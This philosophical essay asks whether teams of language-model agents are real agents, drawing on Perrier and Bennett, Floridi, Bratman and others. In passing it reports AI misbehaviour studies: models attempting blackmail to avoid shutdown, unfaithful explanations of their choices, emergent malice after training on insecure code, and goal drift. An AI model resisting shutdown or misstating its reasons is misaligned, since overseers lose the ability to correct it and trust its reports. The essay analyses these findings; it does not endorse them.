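In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that agents built from language models are not normal agents because they lack a stable identity. In their view, an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent within and between sessions, and not contradict itself too much. They say these agents fail to meet those conditions because of four "pathologies" of language models. Later evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

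*Statelessness.* A language model keeps no record between calls, so Perrier and Bennett regard memory as just more text in the prompt. Within a conversation, this leaves out a lot. For each word fragment that it processes, a model stores sets of numbers that later steps consult. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicts what follows its 101st fragment, it draws on

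$$8 \text{ heads} \times 80 \text{ layers} \times 100 \text{ earlier positions} = 64{,}000$$

such links to the past. Some carry plans. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it steered the line toward that word.

If the conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rereads the transcript and rebuilds these internal states nearly identically. A different model can't use the old states and forms its own, so it might end the line with "habit". If the owner switches the planner to another company's model, the new planner will get the task list but not any intention that the old one hadn't written down.

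Perrier and Bennett are still mostly right about what happens between conversations, since what carries over is text. This makes a team's memory unlike a person's. The owner can delete the note about double charges, and the team may then repeat the mistake. She can also give the whole file to a new member, giving it in seconds information that a human recruit would take months to learn.

Language models are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, just as people answer differently on different days. An agent can vary its steps while keeping its goal, and recent models keep to an assigned goal well under pressure. Perrier and Bennett warned that one contradictory word could ruin a whole plan, but tests kept the team of models that wrote a compiler working toward its goal despite its mistakes.

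Sensitivity to wording remains a serious problem, since even recent models can drift from their goals after reading the record of another agent that did so. Training can also change a model's character in ways that have no human parallel. A model trained to write insecure code began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, whereas a person who learns to do careless work doesn't usually become malicious in other areas.

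Perrier and Bennett object that a model receives only descriptions of the world in language. Chai and Railton mention newer agents built on models that also handle images and physical movements, so the objection no longer applies to every model. It was never very strong, since people also know the world only through signals from their senses.

Perrier and Bennett suspect that engineers can't make models more stable without making them less versatile, and therefore less useful. Teams can avoid this trade-off, because fixed tests and written rules can keep a project steady while the models stay flexible. But teams also make it harder to tell one agent from another, since several members may share a model, tools and parts of a memory.

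### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Suppose the tester rejects a change and writes that it could charge customers twice. On Davidson's account, this concern was the tester's reason only if it caused the rejection. Language models' explanations often fail this test. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

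Humans can also give wrong explanations for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. So humans don't have perfect access to their reasons either, and it is unclear whether they or language models do worse.

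The clearer difference is that we can check a model's reasons by running it again. The owner could give the tester the same code with the risk of double charges removed. If it still rejected the change, the stated reason didn't fully explain its decision. We can't do this with a person because we can't return them to their earlier state. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Beckmann and Butlin report that one direction in this activity tracks how much the model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, this preference is strong for creative writing and weak for phishing emails, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model takes on an "evil" persona. A model's preferences therefore depend partly on which persona is active.

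A team can have a real reason for acting even when a member's explanation of its own behavior is false. The tester may have rejected the change because of a quirk in the prompt and then made up the worry about double charges. If the planner reads that worry and orders a fix because of it, the team has still acted because of the risk of double charges. The same happens in a firm when the board acts on a report whose author had other motives.

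### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to look for understanding behind a model's actions. In his view, language models do statistically what people do by grasping meanings, and their makers have "liberated agency from intelligence". People used to know agents only from nature or religion, as animals, gods and spirits. He considers a language model a new kind of agent, one that learns to act more successfully without understanding anything. Its ability to learn distinguishes it from a sea wave, which has effects but can't improve them. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a later lecture with the same thesis, in which Floridi proposes asking what kind of agency AI has rather than whether it really thinks.

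Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that models don't produce meaningful text alone. Someone has to write a good prompt, notice the errors and ask for corrections. The agent is then the person and the model together. This combined agent has the person's intelligence, so it isn't an example of agency without intelligence.

That description was fair for ChatGPT in 2023, but it fits the checkout team badly because the owner writes one sentence and doesn't know what a retry is. Her intelligence explains why the team works on checkouts, but not why it numbered the payments.

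However, Floridi's evidence is also out of date. To support his claim that the models have no intelligence, he cited their failures at simple logic and arithmetic, including a question that asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Models now prove hard theorems. He could say that they do this without understanding, but he would then need other evidence that understanding is missing. If nothing a model does could count as evidence of understanding, his thesis is a definition of intelligence rather than a discovery about machines.

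Van Lier also thinks Floridi uses "agent" too broadly. An early definition by Floridi and Sanders covers anything that initiates a change in its surroundings, and they accept that this includes earthquakes. But their fuller criteria require an agent to be able to change its own rules, which an earthquake can't do. Van Lier's alternative, an early version of the account with Muñoz-Gil, borrows from the philosopher Edmund Husserl the idea that each person has a style but decides the details of their own behaviour. Models also have recognisable styles and unpredictable outputs, but Van Lier asks whether the style is the model's own or an imitation of ours, and whether a system that can't decline to answer decides anything for itself. Harnesses now let a model stop, wait or hand a task back, which weakens the second doubt.

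### Shared intentions and shared prompts

People who act together usually do more than pursue the same goal side by side. Michael Bratman analysed this in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) and *Shared Intention* (1993). Suppose you and I intend to paint a house together. On his account, roughly:

1. I intend that we paint the house, and so do you.
2. Each of us intends that we do it because of both our intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
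3. All this is common knowledge between us.

If we intend to paint a house together, our plans needn't be identical. You might care only about the colour and I only about the price. But if I plan to paint it all red and you plan to paint it all blue, we don't yet share an intention. The second condition also excludes force. If I intend that we go to New York together and plan to do it by locking you in the boot of my car, your intention plays no part. Bratman adds that full cooperation requires each to be willing to help the other. Two singers who perform a duet perfectly, but would each be delighted to see the other stumble, are not cooperating in his sense.

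The checkout team could meet much of this description. The task list makes the members' plans fit together, all of them can read it, and they might take over one another's work after a breakdown. Bratman explains intentions by what they do, such as settling a question and guiding later plans, so his account doesn't obviously exclude software. But if models have no intentions, they can't share any. The "rabbit" representation has some of the functions of an intention, but only for one line of verse.

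The team differs most from the painters in how its plans can change. A person who has formed an intention tends to resist reopening the question, so a painter who wants the house green instead has to persuade the others. The team's owner can redirect all three models within an hour by rewriting their prompts, without any of them having been persuaded. The painters are united by their intentions toward each other, but much of the team's unity comes from whoever writes the prompts.

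The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together also creates obligations. If two people are walking together and one leaves without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Software can imitate part of this, as when Anthropic's generator and evaluator agreed on a standard for finished work. But if the generator had ignored the standard, its work would have failed a test, and it is hard to see whom the generator would have wronged.

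### Having something to lose

A person has one life and a limited number of years, so what she does with them matters to her. If a team of language models shuts down, someone can restore it from its files. Earlier critics attributed this difference to the precariousness of living things, but copying widens it, because even the permanent loss of one copy may matter very little when others remain.

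Arbel and colleagues think AI agents could nevertheless have enough at stake for the law to influence them, because an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal. They propose a company that humans would own and AIs would run, which could hold property and pay damages. No such company exists yet, but they predict that its AI managers would have a reason to obey the law, since a fine would leave less money for their goals. The managers would also share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies that chose these AIs badly would run out of money, so the surviving companies would each behave like a single agent with consistent aims.

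A fine would matter to such an agent differently than it would to a person. Losing her savings hurts a person even if she had no plans for them. To a team of models whose only goal is to reduce failed checkouts, money would matter only as a means to that goal. If a cheaper program could do the job better, the team should recommend its own replacement, and it would lose nothing it cared about, whereas most employees would if they were replaced.

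Models don't always behave so selflessly. Arbel and colleagues mention experiments in which some tried blackmail to avoid a shutdown. A model might do this because it can't finish its task when it is off, or because it learned from human stories how threatened characters behave. Neither explanation requires it to value its own existence. One could test the first explanation by offering the model a guarantee that a successor would complete the task. If the model believed the guarantee and still resisted, the unfinished task would not explain its resistance.

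### What engineers could change

Engineers could remove several of these differences and are already reducing some. They could give models better memory, the ability to start work unprompted, longer plans and control of robots. They could also make the reasons that models give more accurate, although the stocking experiment suggests that those reasons wouldn't need to be very accurate to match people's.

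Engineers could prevent copying but have little reason to. In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described how a network might learn to exploit the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, so that its knowledge would be lost when that hardware failed. He called this "mortal computation". Nobody could duplicate or restore the members of a team of such networks. But companies mostly want models they can copy, because copying lets them serve millions of customers with one model.

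Mortality would also give the team something it could lose permanently, but the loss would not necessarily matter to the team, just as breaking does not matter to a vase. Jaeger would still ask whether the team made and maintained itself, and Himma would ask whether it was conscious. Engineers might be able to build a team with either property, but building it would not settle which of these properties agency requires.
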